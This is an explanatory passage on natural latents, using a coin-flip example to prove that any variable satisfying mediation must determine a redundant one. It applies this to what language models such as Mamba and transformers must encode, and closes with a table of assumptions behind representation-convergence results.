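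Suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 30% of the time and the other half 70%. Someone draws a coin and flips it in two batches of 1,000. The kind of coin satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation:** if one knows the kind of coin, the first batch gives no further information about the second.
- **Redundancy:** either batch alone is enough to tell the kind of coin, with near certainty.

A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Suppose Alice's model uses the kind of coin, while Bob's uses some other variable that satisfies mediation. Bob's variable must then determine Alice's. Once the value of Bob's variable is fixed, the two batches are independent. Alice's variable can be computed from either batch alone, so the two results are independent but always equal. This is possible only if Alice's variable is constant whenever Bob's is fixed.

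Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the complete record of the first batch as his variable, because it trivially satisfies mediation. For the guarantee to hold, the first batch alone must then determine Alice's variable. The same argument applies to the second batch, so Alice's variable must satisfy redundancy.

The theorem also tolerates small violations of the two conditions. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, the coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Given the second batch, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain about which side won the majority in the first. The coin's bias therefore determines that majority to within 0.12 bits.

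They also expect the bias itself to be an approximate natural latent in cases like this, but the approximation is rough. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias only to within about 0.03, so two batches give slightly different estimates. Rounding the bias makes the estimates agree more often, but the batches then share information that the rounded value leaves out, which violates mediation.

Let the two batches be the two halves of a long text. Either half is enough to tell whether the text is in French, so this property satisfies redundancy. It doesn't satisfy mediation, because the halves also share a topic and an author. But the proof used only the redundancy of Alice's variable, so any variable that satisfies mediation must determine the language. In Mamba, for example, the first half can influence predictions about the second only through the running state, so the state must encode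 the language. In a transformer, this holds only for the activations at all earlier tokens taken together.

"Determine" allows any function, however complicated, so the language need not have its own direction or SAE latent. The theorem also doesn't distinguish French from a property that always accompanies it, since each determines the other.

### Which assumptions do real networks meet?

| Assumption | Do real networks meet it? |
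|---|---|
| The model computes probabilities from f(x)·g(y) | Yes, in most language models and many classifiers |
| There are more outputs than final-layer dimensions | Usually in language models: GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and its smallest version has 768 dimensions. With 10 classes, a classifier could have at most nine dimensions. |
| Both models have the same possible outputs | Only if they use the same tokens. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a version of their result holds for the tokens two models share. |
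| Predictions are equal on every input | No. Perfect training would make them equal, but these models give every text a nonzero probability, so they can't fit data in which some texts never occur. |
| Logits are close | Not guaranteed, because standard training puts little weight on differences between unlikely outputs |
| Later layers preserve distances | Difficult to test, and false wherever a layer discards information |
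| Features are statistically independent | Not in general: French and accented letters, for example, tend to occur together |
| One variable accounts for everything that two parts of an input share | Rarely for a single feature, though a model's entire internal state can do so |
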